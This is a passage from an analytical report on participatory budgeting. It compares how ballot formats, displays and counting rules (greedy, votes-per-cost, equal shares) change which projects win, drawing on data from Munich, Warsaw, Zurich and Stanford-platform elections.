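Consul Democracy, the platform behind Munich's process, comes with two ways to sort projects, at random or by most votes, according to Hausladen. Showing people the votes so far changes only what they see. If the ballots stay the same, so does the final count. The test therefore puts a live tally under consideration, but the tally also depends on other people's ballots. In the earlier notation, if voters are numbered in the order they vote, the ballot of voter i becomes

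bᵢ = rᵢ(E, C(b₁, …, bᵢ₋₁), A).

The organisers now choose a rule for producing the display, and each voter may see something different. The result can depend on who votes first. Suppose one resident always votes for the pool, one always votes for the trees, and three vote for whichever is ahead. If the pool's supporter votes first and the trees' supporter votes last, the pool wins by 4 to 1. If those two swap places, the trees win by the same margin.

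Following the leader can be reasonable if people know different things about the quality of the projects, as in the model by Han and colleagues, because other people's votes are then evidence. But the three followers in this example add no knowledge, so a lead of 4 to 1 provides little more evidence than the first vote did.

### Voters and outside advice

Gelauff and Goel list eligibility as a setting separate from the voting method. Deciding who may vote can change the result, but it does so by changing whose ballots exist, and everyone who votes gets the same question, display and count. Organisers on the Stanford platform can also void votes afterwards, for example if the voter turns out to live elsewhere. Under a literal reading of the third part of the test, voiding a vote would be aggregation. It seems more sensible to start the count from the accepted ballots, because the eligibility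 check depends on who the voter is, not on what she marked.

Like campaigns and social media, a newspaper's guide to the projects is outside the voting method because the organisers do not control it, even though it may influence more votes than anything on the ballot. If the city put the guide on the voting page, it would become part of consideration.

The official site can also give personal advice. In Hausladen's proposed design, FairFeed, residents describe their interests in their own words, a language model turns the description into topics they want or want to avoid, and the site lists matching proposals first. It also moves up proposals that few people have seen. This ordering is part of consideration, even though residents may see different lists. Letting residents reject proposals as well as support them is part of elicitation, because it adds a possible answer. Rejections also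 move those proposals down other residents' lists, so one person's answer affects what others see, as with a live tally.

### Agenda-setting as a fourth component

The choice of projects for the ballot is the hardest thing to leave out, because it can eliminate most proposals before the final vote. In Paris in 2025, residents submitted 2,079 proposals and voted on 261, according to Hausladen's figures. Munich received 1,043 that year, and only 20 reached the final vote.

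An example by Rey and colleagues shows why no other component can make up for a project missing from the shortlist. Five people have money for three equally priced projects. All five would rank the same project first, but only one of them thinks of it before seeing the shortlist. She proposes it, the others discover that they want it, and it wins with five votes. If she had not proposed it, the organisers could not have funded it with any ballot, display or counting rule, and the ballots would not have shown that anything was missing.

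Shortlisting can also follow a formal rule, much as counting does. Rey and colleagues consider rules that accept every proposal, choose a shortlist representing as many proposers as possible, or keep one project from each group of similar ones. In their example, five people propose nine projects. A rule of the second kind, which lets the shortlist cost up to twice the budget, keeps six. Only two of the six are on every shortlist that represents the proposers as well as possible. The other four are chosen by a tie-breaking rule that favours lower-numbered projects. Software could do some of this work, though *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) warns that simply asking a language model for a shortlist may miss the most popular projects.

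One argument against making agenda-setting a fourth component is that it is often a complete process of its own. The round of likes that chose Munich's 20 finalists, for example, was a vote with its own question, display and count. The order of the proposals was part of consideration in that vote, and it may have helped set the agenda for the final one. Calling the earlier vote a component of the final vote would put a whole voting method inside one part of another.

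This argument does not cover screening by officials, who may remove a project without any vote, and such screening can be awkward to classify. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025) reports that São Paulo moved its public vote to after the feasibility check in 2025, with 40% less frustration over winning proposals that later proved unfeasible. When the check came after the vote, officials could reject a winner while every ballot stayed the same, so the check would count as aggregation under the test. Now the same check happens before anyone votes and falls outside all three components. The new order also lets residents support another project if they learn in time that their favourite is impossible.

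Most theorists of participatory budgeting take the shortlist as given. *Participatory Budgeting* (2020) assumes that someone has already filtered the projects, and Rey and Maly treat shortlisting as an extension of the standard model. This assumption is reasonable for comparing ballots or counting rules, because a fair comparison needs the same projects in each case. Leaving out shortlisting would be a serious omission in a study of who controls a city's spending, since an official who removes a project from the list has more power over it than anyone who designs the ballot. It is probably clearest to treat agenda-setting as a separate stage before the vote and any veto after the vote as part of aggregation, even if the same officials make both decisions.

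## Measuring the components separately

Measuring how much a component matters requires changing it, leaving the others alone and comparing the votes. Recounting the same ballots under a different rule does this for aggregation. Elicitation and consideration require new ballots from comparable voters, or a good estimate of what those ballots would have been. Gelauff and Goel used both on votes from real budget processes.

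### Two ballots from the same voter

Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Participatory Budgeting Preferences Data Set*, released anonymised votes by about 125,000 people on 1,499 projects. The data include 124 official ballots and 38 research ballots, where "ballot" means the form used in one election, not one person's vote. Of the research ballots, 18 are knapsack, 18 are rankings and 2 are K-approval. In elections with a research ballot, residents who had voted officially saw a consent text and could then vote again on the same projects in another format, but this second vote did not count. If an election had several research formats, the software gave each voter one at random.

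Paired ballots are two ballots in different formats that the same voter fills out on the same options. Comparing formats across cities is difficult mainly because a city that uses knapsack voting has different residents and projects from one that uses K-approval. If voters choose cheaper projects on one of their paired ballots than on the other, these differences cannot be the reason.

Comparing a voter's two ballots is of little use if people click through the second one at random. To check whether they did, Gelauff and Goel measured how much money each voter's official ballot and second, research ballot had in common. For example, two ballots that share a $50,000 project and a $20,000 project overlap by $70,000. The researchers then compared the voter's official ballot with everyone else's research ballots in the same way. In most elections, the typical voter's own research ballot overlapped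 with their official ballot at least as much as anyone else's did. Even in the election with the weakest result, it overlapped at least as much as 88% of the research ballots did. So people were not clicking at random, but this check doesn't rule out that they became more careful about money between the two ballots.

### Ballots computed from a ranking

An inferred ballot is a ballot that researchers compute from another ballot, such as the knapsack votes computed from Boston's paper rankings. Gelauff and Goel use a single ranking to infer both a knapsack ballot and a 4-approval ballot, which contains the top four projects.

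Suppose the budget is 100 and a voter ranks five projects that cost 60, 50, 20, 10 and 10, in that order. The inferred 4-approval ballot contains the first four, with an average cost of 35. The inferred knapsack ballot skips the project that costs 50 and contains the other four, with an average cost of 25. Both ballots use the same ranking, so the gap of 10, or 0.10 of the budget, comes entirely from their different limits.

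Inferred knapsack ballots look fairly similar to real ones. In seven elections, people cast an official knapsack vote and then ranked projects on a research ballot. In the median election, the typical voter's real knapsack overlapped with her own inferred knapsack at least as much as with 97% of all inferred knapsacks. The figure was 89% when the researchers part-funded the project that did not fit instead of skipping it.

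### Three differences in cost

For each ballot, Gelauff and Goel took the average cost of the selected projects. They subtracted one ballot's average from the other's, divided the difference by the election's budget, and averaged the results over the voters. They tested each election's result for significance by resampling its voters 1,000 times. The next table shows the averages over elections. A positive number means that voters selected cheaper projects on the ballot named second.

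| Ballots compared | What differs | Elections | Average difference | Significantly positive | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-approval and knapsack | The limit and the screen | 17 | 0.041 | 13 | 2 |
| Inferred knapsack and knapsack | The screen, including its question | 8 | 0.020 | 6 | 0 |
| Inferred 4-approval and inferred knapsack | The limit | 31 | 0.016 | 18 | 1 |

All three comparisons keep the voter and the projects fixed. The comparison of K-approval with knapsack fixes nothing else, so it measures the combined effect of switching formats. In a city with $1 million to spend, a difference of 0.041 means that the projects on a typical K-approval ballot cost $41,000 more on average than those on the same person's knapsack ballot.

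Comparing real with inferred knapsack ballots also holds the spending limit constant. Both kinds of ballot have to fit the budget, but on the knapsack screen the voter chooses projects that fit while watching a live total, and on the ranking screen she only ranks projects. Gelauff and Goel therefore attribute the difference of 0.020 to the interface and the information it provides.

Inferred 4-approval and inferred knapsack ballots come from the same ranking on the same screen, so only the limit differs. The published table lists 31 elections, although its summary row gives 29, and the average of 0.016 is correct for all 31. The table shows that 4-approval was significantly more expensive in 18 of the 31, although Gelauff and Goel say this of nearly all elections. In nine others the difference rounds to zero. In five of those nine, the most expensive projects also cost the same on both ballots,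 presumably because the voters ranked no more than four projects and could afford all of them, so neither limit had any effect.

The averages also hide how much the effect of knapsack ballots on costs varies between elections. Five of the 17 elections with K-approval and knapsack ballots account for about four-fifths of the total difference, and the difference averages only 0.011 in the other twelve.

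### The most expensive projects on each ballot

The average cost of a voter's projects can fall even if she keeps all the expensive ones. If she has selected projects that cost 30, 20 and 10, adding one that costs 4 lowers the average from 20 to 16. This can easily happen with a knapsack ballot, since voters often have only enough money left for a cheap project. Gelauff and Goel therefore repeated each comparison using only the three most expensive projects on each ballot, and again using only the most expensive one.

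The difference in cost between K-approval and knapsack drops from 0.041 for all selected projects to 0.021 for the top three, and to about half a percentage point for the most expensive project. A voter's most expensive project cost significantly more under K-approval in five elections and significantly more under knapsack in another five, so neither format seems to make that project consistently more expensive.

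The effect of the screen disappears and may even reverse. In seven of the eight elections, more voters had a costlier top three on the real knapsack ballot than on the inferred one, the opposite of what one would expect if the budget bar made people frugal. But the differences are tiny, and significant in only two elections. Gelauff and Goel suggest that people think about cost mainly when choosing among the cheaper projects, and may "upgrade" the expensive ones while economising on the rest.

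The spending limit affects the cost of the most expensive project by 0.017 on average, about as much as it affects the whole ballot, but the direction varies between elections. Counting only significant differences, the most expensive project cost more on the inferred 4-approval ballot in 14 elections and on the inferred knapsack ballot in 9. A spending limit can lead to a more expensive choice because a 4-approval ballot stops after four projects, while a knapsack ballot continues as long as there is money. If a voter ranks projects that cost 10, 10, 20, 10 and 40, in that order, and the budget covers all five, her most expensive project costs 20 under 4-approval and 40 under knapsack.

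### Adding the differences up

If switching from K-approval to knapsack changes both the limit and the screen, the separate effects should add up to the total. Let A and N be the average costs on real K-approval and knapsack ballots, and let A* and N* be the same averages for inferred ballots. Then

A − N = (A − A*) + (A* − N*) + (N* − N).

This holds for any numbers because A* and N* cancel. The first bracket compares a real approval ballot with one inferred from a ranking, so it shows whether asking people to rank changes which projects they pick. The second bracket gives the effect of the limit, and the third the effect of the screen.

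The arithmetic below is this report's, since Gelauff and Goel do not add up their results this way. Election 152 is the only election in their data for which they report the total, the limit and the screen directly. Its official ballot used knapsack voting, and its research ballots used K-approval and ranking.

| Election 152 | All selected projects | Three most expensive | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
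| Total (A − N) | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.090 |
| Limit (A* − N*) | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Screen (N* − N) | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Left over | 0.006 | −0.008 | 0.005 |

For all selected projects, the screen accounts for 0.090 of the 0.116 difference and the limit for 0.020, leaving only 0.006 for the ranking step. For the most expensive project, the limit accounts for most of the difference. So the spending limit stopped people from choosing some of the big projects, while the knapsack screen was associated with choosing more small projects, or cheaper ones.

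Gelauff and Goel report the total, the ranking step and the limit for nine other elections. Subtracting the ranking step and the limit from the total gives the screen effect. On average, the total is 0.062, the ranking step is 0.004 and the limit is 0.025, which leaves 0.033 for the screen. The screen effect is positive in eight of the nine elections and ranges from −0.007 to 0.076.

These sums are rough because the figures do not all describe the same ballots. In election 152, the total comes from 204 voters, the screen effect from 226 and the limit from 228. Most voters who filled in the approval ballot probably did not also rank, since the software assigned research formats at random. The inferred approval ballots also differ in length. To measure the ranking step, Gelauff and Goel took as many projects from the ranking as the voter had actually approved, but to measure the limit they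 always took four. In seven of the nine elections, the ranking step is the same for all selected projects as for the top three, which suggests that voters there approved at most three. If so, the 0.033 also includes any difference in cost between the top three and the top four projects in a ranking.

### How well the estimates hold up

Election 152 accounts for slightly more than half of the average screen effect of 0.020. The average over the other seven elections is 0.011. The subtraction for the nine other elections suggests that the screen effect is not limited to election 152, but it is too rough to show how large the effect usually is.

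A limit on the length of rankings could produce the same pattern. Suppose the budget is 100 and a voter, who may rank only four projects, ranks ones that cost 30, 20, 15 and 10. Her inferred knapsack ballot contains those four, with an average cost of 18.75, and leaves 25 unspent. On the knapsack screen she selects the same four and adds two that cost 10 and 5, so the average falls to 15. This looks like a screen effect of nearly 0.04 of the budget, although her preferences have not changed. Her three most expensive projects are the same on both ballots, much as in the real data. Gelauff and Goel acknowledge that some rankings may be too short, but they do not report how much of the 0.020 this could explain. Anyone with the data could check by looking at voters whose inferred knapsack left enough money for another project.

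Inferring ballots from rankings also assumes that people would vote according to those rankings, and many do not. Yang and colleagues asked their 180 students to select five of 24 projects and, a few screens later, to select and rank five. Only 41% chose the same five both times, though 77% changed at most one. An approval ballot inferred from the ranking would be wrong for most of these students, usually by one project.

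Such errors matter for the cost comparison only if they favour expensive or cheap projects. Gelauff and Goel's comparison of real with inferred approval ballots is a fair test of this, and the average difference over 11 elections is just 0.005. For each voter's most expensive choice, however, the difference is 0.012, and in 10 of the 11 elections more voters had the costlier one on the real approval ballot. Ranking seems to make people a little less keen on their most expensive choice. This may be because they think longer, as Gelauff and Goel suggest, or because some organisers ask them to rank by value for money.

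Nobody in either study voted twice in the same format. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so we can't tell how many of the students would have changed a project even if the format had stayed the same.

The order of the ballots is another possible problem. As in the earlier experiments by Goel and colleagues, the research ballot always came after the official one, and only volunteers filled it in. K-approval came first in 16 of the 17 elections that compare it with knapsack, so voters might have chosen cheaper projects the second time because they had thought more about the options. Election 152 counts against this, because its knapsack ballot came first and voters still chose cheaper projects on it. In one election in the screen comparison, 740 voters ranked first and filled in the knapsack afterwards, and the difference was still in the usual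 direction, at 0.014. Order therefore probably does not explain the direction of the results, but it could well affect their size.

A more basic limitation is that the screen effect combines the change of question, which is elicitation, with the live total, which is consideration. Even an exact estimate of this effect would not show whether adding a live total to a K-approval ballot would make voters choose cheaper projects.

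### Experiments that vary the format or the display

*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* randomly assigned each of its 1,800 participants to one of six ballot formats and one of four invented elections, with about 75 people in each combination. Each participant voted only once, so the order of the formats could not affect the results. But the screen showed costs with only some formats, so the formats also differed in the information they gave voters.

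*Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) instead randomised how the proposal was presented. It asked 200 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, to vote on a street redesign in a fictional city. Half read about it on a page with text and still images, and the other half watched narrated 360-degree videos with the same facts. Everyone could then question two chatbots before voting. They approved or rejected six aspects of the plan, ranked the six, and voted yes or no on the whole plan.

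The videos changed what people remembered. When asked to write down what they could recall, people who had seen the videos wrote an average of 22 words, compared with 16 in the other group, and got more of the numbers right. But the two groups voted almost the same way, with 97% and 95% in favour of the plan. Those who had seen the videos ranked traffic as somewhat more important, but this difference was not significant after a correction for testing six aspects.

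The format mattered more than the display for one aspect, the loss of parking. It drew more disapproval than any other aspect, yet it came fourth in the ranking, ahead of two aspects that fewer people disapproved of. Hausladen and colleagues think people found it hard to judge the aspects one at a time, since removing parking makes room for the trees.

This is only weak evidence that display has little effect on votes. When nearly everyone approves, a better presentation can change very few votes, and the chatbots may have given the text readers information they had missed. The participants also had no budget to divide, so the results don't show whether displaying costs leads people to choose cheaper projects.

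### Two formats, two displays and two rules

An experiment could separate the components by randomising ballot format and display independently. Half the voters get a K-approval ballot and half get a knapsack ballot. Within each group, a random half see a plain screen, where each project's cost appears only after a click. The rest see a budget screen, with the costs beside the titles and a live total. All four groups can find the same facts. The software should tell K-approval voters that their selected projects may cost more than the budget, so that they do not mistake the live total for a limit.

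Suppose the average cost of the selected projects, as a share of the budget, turns out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain screen | Budget screen |
|---|---|---|
| K-approval | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Knapsack | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Comparing two cells in the same column gives the effect of elicitation, since the display is the same. This effect is 0.03 with the plain screen and 0.05 with the budget screen. Comparing two cells in the same row gives the effect of consideration, which is 0.02 on K-approval ballots and 0.04 on knapsack ballots. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) calls each of these a conditional main effect, the effect of one factor while the others stay fixed at particular settings.

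One can also average each factor's effect over the levels of the other factor, which is how *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines a main effect. The main effect of the format is 0.04 and that of the display is 0.03. The interaction is the difference between the format's effects under the two displays, 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. It would be zero if the display had the same effect with both formats.

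A comparison of ordinary K-approval and knapsack ballots may correspond to the diagonal of this table, from 0.22 to 0.15. It would give the total difference of 0.07 but not the values in the two cells in between, which an organiser needs if she wants to change only the format or only the screen.

To measure the effect of aggregation, the researchers count each group's ballots under two rules, such as greedy and votes-per-cost aggregation, which gives eight sets of winners. Any difference between a group's two sets comes from the rule. Comparing groups under the same rule shows whether the format or the display changed the winners as well as the ballots. The researchers should tell all the voters the same thing about how the count works, so that the groups don't also differ in what they were told.

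A group produces only one set of winners under each rule, and a few votes might change it. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* therefore draws 40 voters at random from each group, counts their ballots, and repeats this 200 times. If a playground wins in 190 of the draws with one display and 20 with another, chance is an unlikely explanation, whereas 110 and 90 would be little evidence that the display matters.

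The knapsack ballot with a plain screen is the hardest of the four to build, because the software has to reject selections that cost too much, and the voter learns something about costs from each rejection. Checking the total only when she submits the ballot minimizes what she learns, but she may get annoyed and give up.

People who give up can bias the comparison, because those who remain in one group may no longer resemble those in another. In Gelauff and Goel's data, the effect of ballot format on dropout is uncertain. Among official ballots, voters were more likely to abandon those in the knapsack format. But when the software assigned research formats at random, fewer people abandoned the knapsack ballot than the ranking ballot, although the knapsack ballot took longer. Cities that choose knapsack voting may recruit different voters, and in the research ballots, the ranking screen may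 have confused people who had just used a very similar approval screen. Researchers making the comparison would therefore have to report how many people in each group started and how many finished.

The simplest approach would be to run the experiment as a research ballot after an official vote. Everyone would have seen the same official ballot, so differences between the four groups would still be due to the random assignment. Those differences might be smaller than in a first vote, because people would already have made up their minds. Using the four versions for the official vote would avoid this problem, but residents could reasonably complain that some of them could support more projects than others.

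Paired ballots need fewer voters because each person is compared with herself. With random groups, the number needed depends on how much voters differ. If the average cost of a person's projects has a standard deviation of 0.10 of the budget across voters, about 800 voters in total would give an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.02. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 3,100.

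## How the effect of one component depends on the others

In the invented experiment with two formats and two displays, the budget screen lowered costs more on knapsack ballots than on K-approval ballots. Ballots and counting rules can interact in the same way. Switching from K-approval to knapsack may change the winners under one rule but not under another. An organiser who hears that knapsack ballots favour cheap projects should therefore ask which rule produced that result.

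### Changing both the ballot and the rule

The thirteen voters in the opening example had a budget of 100 and four projects: a pool (80), a bike path (40), trees (30) and street lights (30). So far we have changed either the ballot or the counting rule, but not both. If we change both, the voters use knapsack ballots, which give the pool 5 votes and each of the other projects 8, and we divide each project's votes by its cost. This gives about 0.06 for the pool, 0.20 for the bike path, and 0.27 each for the trees and the lights. The trees and lights are funded first, for 60, and the bike path uses the remaining 40.

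| | Greedy | Votes-per-cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2-approval | Pool | Bike path, trees, lights |
| Knapsack | Bike path, trees, lights | Bike path, trees, lights |

Under greedy aggregation, the new ballot raises the number of funded projects from one to three. Under votes-per-cost aggregation, it has no effect on the winners. If the effects of the two changes added up, making both would fund 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 projects, more than the ballot contains. The actual number is three, so the interaction is −2. Either change alone is enough to defeat the pool, and adding the other doesn't fund any more projects.

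The same is true of printing the costs in larger type. Two ballots, two displays and two rules make eight combinations, and the pool wins only in the original one.

The pool still receives eight fewer votes with the new ballot under either rule. A researcher who looked only at the winners under votes-per-cost aggregation would miss this and might wrongly conclude that people vote the same way on both ballots.

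Two changes can also have an effect only when they are made together. Suppose a city has 100 to spend and can build either a library for 70 or a playground for 50. Six voters want only the library, two want only the playground, and three like both but prefer the playground.

| | Library votes | Playground votes | Greedy | Votes-per-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-approval | 9 | 5 | Library | Library |
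| Knapsack | 6 | 5 | Library | Playground |

A city that tried the knapsack ballot alone one year and votes-per-cost aggregation alone the next would build the library both times. It might conclude that neither change affects the outcome, but if it adopted both together, it would build the playground instead.

### Warsaw changes its ballot

Warsaw used knapsack ballots for its 2018 and 2019 votes. In 2020 it switched to K-approval, with up to 15 projects per voter in each district. Szczupska (2025), in *Cost Considerations in Participatory Budgeting*, compares the two years before the switch with the two years after. (Her conclusion swaps the years, but the rest of the article is consistent with her tables.) The next table gives average costs in złoty (PLN), excluding the city-wide projects that Warsaw introduced in 2020.

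| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Knapsack | Knapsack | 15-approval | 15-approval |
| Cost of a project on the list | 96,292 | 94,964 | 148,588 | 158,610 |
| Cost of a project selected by a voter | 142,069 | 143,791 | 210,453 | 233,176 |
| Cost of a winning project | 68,135 | 73,352 | 150,896 | 170,477 |
| Number of winning projects | 881 | 850 | 385 | 341 |

The average winning project cost about 70,000 PLN under knapsack and over 150,000 PLN under 15-approval, which produced fewer than half as many winners.

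But Warsaw changed the voting areas as well as the ballot. In 2018 it held 92 separate votes, most of them for small parts of a district, with an average budget of about 670,000 PLN each. In 2020 it merged these into 18 district votes with an average budget of 3.2 million PLN each. A project costing 700,000 PLN would have exceeded the average budget in 2018, whatever ballot was used. People also proposed bigger projects once the areas were larger, and the average project on the list cost about 60% more.

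The longer, more expensive lists explain much of the increase, though apparently not all of it. In the knapsack years, winning projects cost 29% and 23% less than the average project on the list. In the K-approval years, they cost 2% and 7% more. The costs on individual ballots are weaker evidence, because the average project selected by a voter became about 55% more expensive, which is no more than the increase for the average project on the list.

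Szczupska adjusts for the larger budgets by dividing each project's cost by its election's budget. She then calculates the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between this relative cost and the project's popularity, which was −0.13 in 2018 and −0.02 in 2019, then 0.33 in 2020 and 0.36 in 2021. So relatively expensive projects got more votes after the switch, as one would expect if voters no longer had to fit their choices into a budget.

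However, merging the areas might have had a similar effect. When a whole district votes together, a large park can attract votes from every neighbourhood, while a few benches will mostly attract votes from people nearby. The Warsaw results can't show how much of the effect came from the merger and how much from the ballot. They also can't show whether the ballot's effect depends on the counting rule, because the city used greedy aggregation in all four years.

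### The same 37 projects from two ballots

Szczupska's experiment avoids most of these problems. At the end of 2020, 180 Warsaw residents voted on 50 real projects from earlier years, with an imaginary budget of 10 million PLN. Each used both a knapsack ballot and a 10-approval ballot on the Stanford platform, in random order.

Selected projects cost an average of 1.05 million PLN on the knapsack ballots and 1.40 million on the 10-approval ballots. The difference is 3.5% of the budget, close to the 4.1% that Gelauff and Goel found in real elections. In nearly all of those elections, voters filled in the K-approval ballot first, but about half of the Warsaw participants started with knapsack. Ballot order alone is therefore less likely to explain why voters choose cheaper projects on knapsack ballots.

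Szczupska then counted both sets of ballots under two rules.

| | Greedy | Votes-per-cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10-approval | 10 winners, average cost 999,990 PLN | 37 winners, average cost 250,953 PLN |
| Knapsack | 21 winners, average cost 474,217 PLN | 37 winners, average cost 250,953 PLN |

Greedy aggregation funded more than twice as many projects with knapsack ballots as with 10-approval ballots, a difference of 11. Votes-per-cost aggregation funded the same 37 projects with both. The interaction is therefore 0 − 11 = −11 projects, and it has the same form as in the example with thirteen voters.

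The rule also changed some results on which the two ballots agreed. Nine projects won on both ballots under greedy aggregation, but only five of them also won on both ballots when Szczupska divided each project's votes by its cost.

This comparison has a few limitations. Twenty participants left the knapsack ballot empty and one left the 10-approval ballot empty, so the two counts don't cover quite the same people. A random draw settled a tie in the greedy count of the 10-approval ballots, although Szczupska reports that the other outcome would have led to similar conclusions. The knapsack screen had a live budget bar, so the effect of the spending limit again can't be separated from the effect of the display. Szczupska also recruited many of the participants through the city's website and Facebook groups about participatory budgeting, where people are probably more interested in project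 costs than most people are.

### Why dividing by cost can absorb the effect of the ballot

Take two projects, i and j, with vᵢ and vⱼ votes and costs cᵢ and cⱼ. Greedy aggregation puts i ahead of j if

vᵢ / vⱼ > 1,

and votes-per-cost aggregation puts i ahead of j if

vᵢ / vⱼ > cᵢ / cⱼ.

Changing the ballot format can change the order of two projects only if it moves the ratio of their votes across the aggregation rule's threshold. The knapsack ballot lowers the ratio of pool votes to bike path votes from 13/9 (1.44) to 5/8 (0.63). This crosses the greedy rule's threshold of 1, so the bike path moves ahead of the pool. Under the votes-per-cost rule, the threshold is the ratio of their costs, 80/40 = 2, so the bike path is ahead with either ballot.

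For the library and the playground, the ratio falls from 9/5 = 1.8 to 6/5 = 1.2. It stays above 1 but crosses the votes-per-cost threshold of 70/50 = 1.4. Dividing by cost moves the threshold, so it may change which pairs of projects are sensitive to the ballot.

If costs vary widely, though, most of the thresholds are far from the actual votes. In the Warsaw experiment, the 37 winners under votes-per-cost aggregation cost about 250,000 PLN on average, and the other 13 projects about 2.8 million. A typical loser therefore needed roughly eleven times as many votes as a typical winner to rank above it, and changing the ballot will rarely shift votes by that much.

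The effect of a spending limit also depends on which projects lose votes. According to *Direct Democracy and the Stanford Participatory Budgeting Platform*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the limit mainly restricts how many costlier projects voters can add to their favourites. Votes-per-cost aggregation tends to rank those projects near the bottom anyway, so removing votes from them makes little difference.

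The two ballots may have led to the same result partly because votes had so little influence on it under this rule. The 37 winners fit into the budget, so a city that funded the cheapest projects first, without counting any votes, would also have funded at least 37. Because there were only 50 projects to choose from, at least 24 of the winners would have been the same.

### Six ballot formats and two rules

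Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, in *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World*, tested more formats in an experiment with 1,800 people, and compared greedy aggregation with the Method of Equal Shares. They recruited the participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The four elections were set in an imaginary city with $500,000 to spend. Two had 10 projects and two had 20, and they took the project descriptions and costs from real participatory budgeting processes.

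The six formats were approval of up to five projects, a knapsack ballot, a full ranking by value, a full ranking by value for money, 100 points to distribute, and threshold approval. Each combination of election and format had roughly 75 voters. On average, 58 of them passed a short test of whether they remembered the task and their own vote, and only their ballots were counted.

To see how stable the results were, the researchers counted each of their 200 random draws of 40 voters under both rules and recorded how often each project won. If a project wins in a share f of the draws, its entropy is

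−f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

This is 0 if the project always wins or always loses, and 1 if it wins half the time. With f = 0.95 it is about 0.29. The average over the projects measures how much the result depends on who happens to vote.

Measuring the effect of the ballot format requires comparing the winners across formats, because entropy does not capture this effect. A project that wins every draw with knapsack ballots and none with approval ballots has an entropy of 0 in both cases, although its success depends entirely on the format.

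With equal shares, the results depended little on the ballot format or the draw. Most projects won in nearly every draw with all six formats, or in hardly any draw with any of them. Greedy aggregation usually funded different projects with different formats, and its results also varied more between draws. With knapsack ballots, however, it was about as stable as equal shares in two of the four elections. So the ballot format can affect how stable a rule is, as well as which projects win.

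The test understates the role of chance, because two draws of 40 people from the same 58 have about 28 people in common on average. Fairstein and colleagues therefore also tried draws of 10, 20 and 30. The results became less stable, but the format still made little difference under equal shares. Each format had its own group of voters, so some of the variation under greedy aggregation may come from differences between these small groups, especially where two projects were close.

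### What the six screens showed

The formats also differed in what voters saw. Fairstein and colleagues write that the screen displayed project costs only for points and value for money, "where it is needed to form a vote". But people can distribute points without knowing any costs, while a knapsack ballot is hard to fill in without them. Elsewhere they say that knapsack and value for money require voters to know the budget or the costs. The knapsack screen showed how much of the budget was left, so voters could at least have found a project's cost by selecting it and seeing how the amount changed.

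"Points" may be a slip for "knapsack", but on either reading only some people saw the costs. The variation under greedy aggregation therefore combines the effects of elicitation and consideration, and the results under equal shares were stable despite differences in both. If anything, this makes equal shares look more robust, but it does not show how much of the variation under greedy aggregation would disappear if every screen showed the costs.

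The ballot format may also change how much people use the rest of the display. All the screens had a map and labelled the projects by category, but people with K-approval ballots reported being influenced by the map more than people with any other format did. The researchers suspect that an easy ballot leaves voters with more attention for other information. If so, adding a map to a K-approval ballot will affect votes more than adding one to a value-for-money ranking, though the evidence is voters' own accounts of their decisions.

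### Equal budgets or low costs?

The version of equal shares in this experiment funds the project with the lowest cost per supporter, so its first choice is the same as with votes-per-cost aggregation. The stability could therefore come from dividing by cost rather than from the equal budgets.

The project costs in the full version, *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, make this plausible. In one of the larger elections, a public toilet cost $320,000 and markers for fire hydrants cost $8,000. If all 40 voters in a draw approved the toilet, it would cost $8,000 per supporter, the same as the hydrant markers with a single vote. The eleven cheapest projects in this election cost $408,000 together, and the remaining budget is too small for any other project. A rule that funded these eleven without looking at the ballots would select the same projects in every format and draw.

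Real vote totals from the other large election look similar. According to Pabulib, 36 of the 74 people who used approval ballots voted for security cameras, which cost $105,000. A set of small book-exchange libraries cost $13,000, so five votes would have put it ahead in votes per dollar. On the knapsack ballots, it received 43 votes from 70 people.

The experiment compared equal shares only with ordinary greedy aggregation. Counting the same ballots by votes per cost as well would have shown how much of the stability comes from the costs alone. Yang and colleagues made this comparison, using the ballots from their 180 students in Zurich. For each pair of formats, they counted how many of the 24 projects won with one format and lost with the other, and averaged this count over nine budgets. Replacing one winner with another counts as two.

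| | Without dividing by cost | Dividing by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.69 | 1.79 |
| Equal shares | 1.13 | 1.24 |

Equal shares reduced the effect of the format by about a third, whether or not the rule favoured cheap projects. Dividing by cost did not reduce it. This suggests that giving each voter an equal budget itself has some stabilising effect. Every student used all six formats, so differences between people can't explain these results.

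Project costs and ballot design explain the contrast with Warsaw. Every project in the Zurich experiment cost either 5,000 or 10,000 francs, so the votes-per-cost threshold for any two projects was never more than 2. None of the six formats had a spending limit. Changing the format shifted votes between projects for reasons unrelated to cost, and dividing by cost doesn't offset a shift between two projects with the same cost.

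The evidence for equal shares is still modest. An average of 1.13 is some way from no effect, and most of the disagreement came from one format, which let students approve as many projects as they liked. The other five formats led to similar winners under every rule. One of the researchers, Dominik Peters, helped invent equal shares.

### Can the organiser choose any ballot?

Fairstein and colleagues conclude that an organiser who uses equal shares can choose "almost any reasonable input format" without worrying that it will distort the result. If they are right, a city could choose the ballot that is easiest to print or explain. They recommend K-approval, which their participants found the easiest to use.

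But nothing real depended on their participants' votes. People earned a bonus for remembering what they had done, and no one was going to get a library or lose one. Residents with a real budget may think harder about costs when the ballot tells them to, which would make the format matter more. (The Zurich students had a little more at stake, since their pay depended partly on how much money went to projects they had selected.)

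The conclusion also depends on how the researchers converted ballots into benefits. They assumed that a voter gets a benefit of 1 from each project she selects and 0 from the rest. For rankings of m projects, they gave the project in place k a benefit of m − k, so each voter counted as a supporter of every project except the one she ranked last. A city could reasonably count only the top five as supported, but that would be a different aggregation rule, and nobody has shown that its results would be equally stable.

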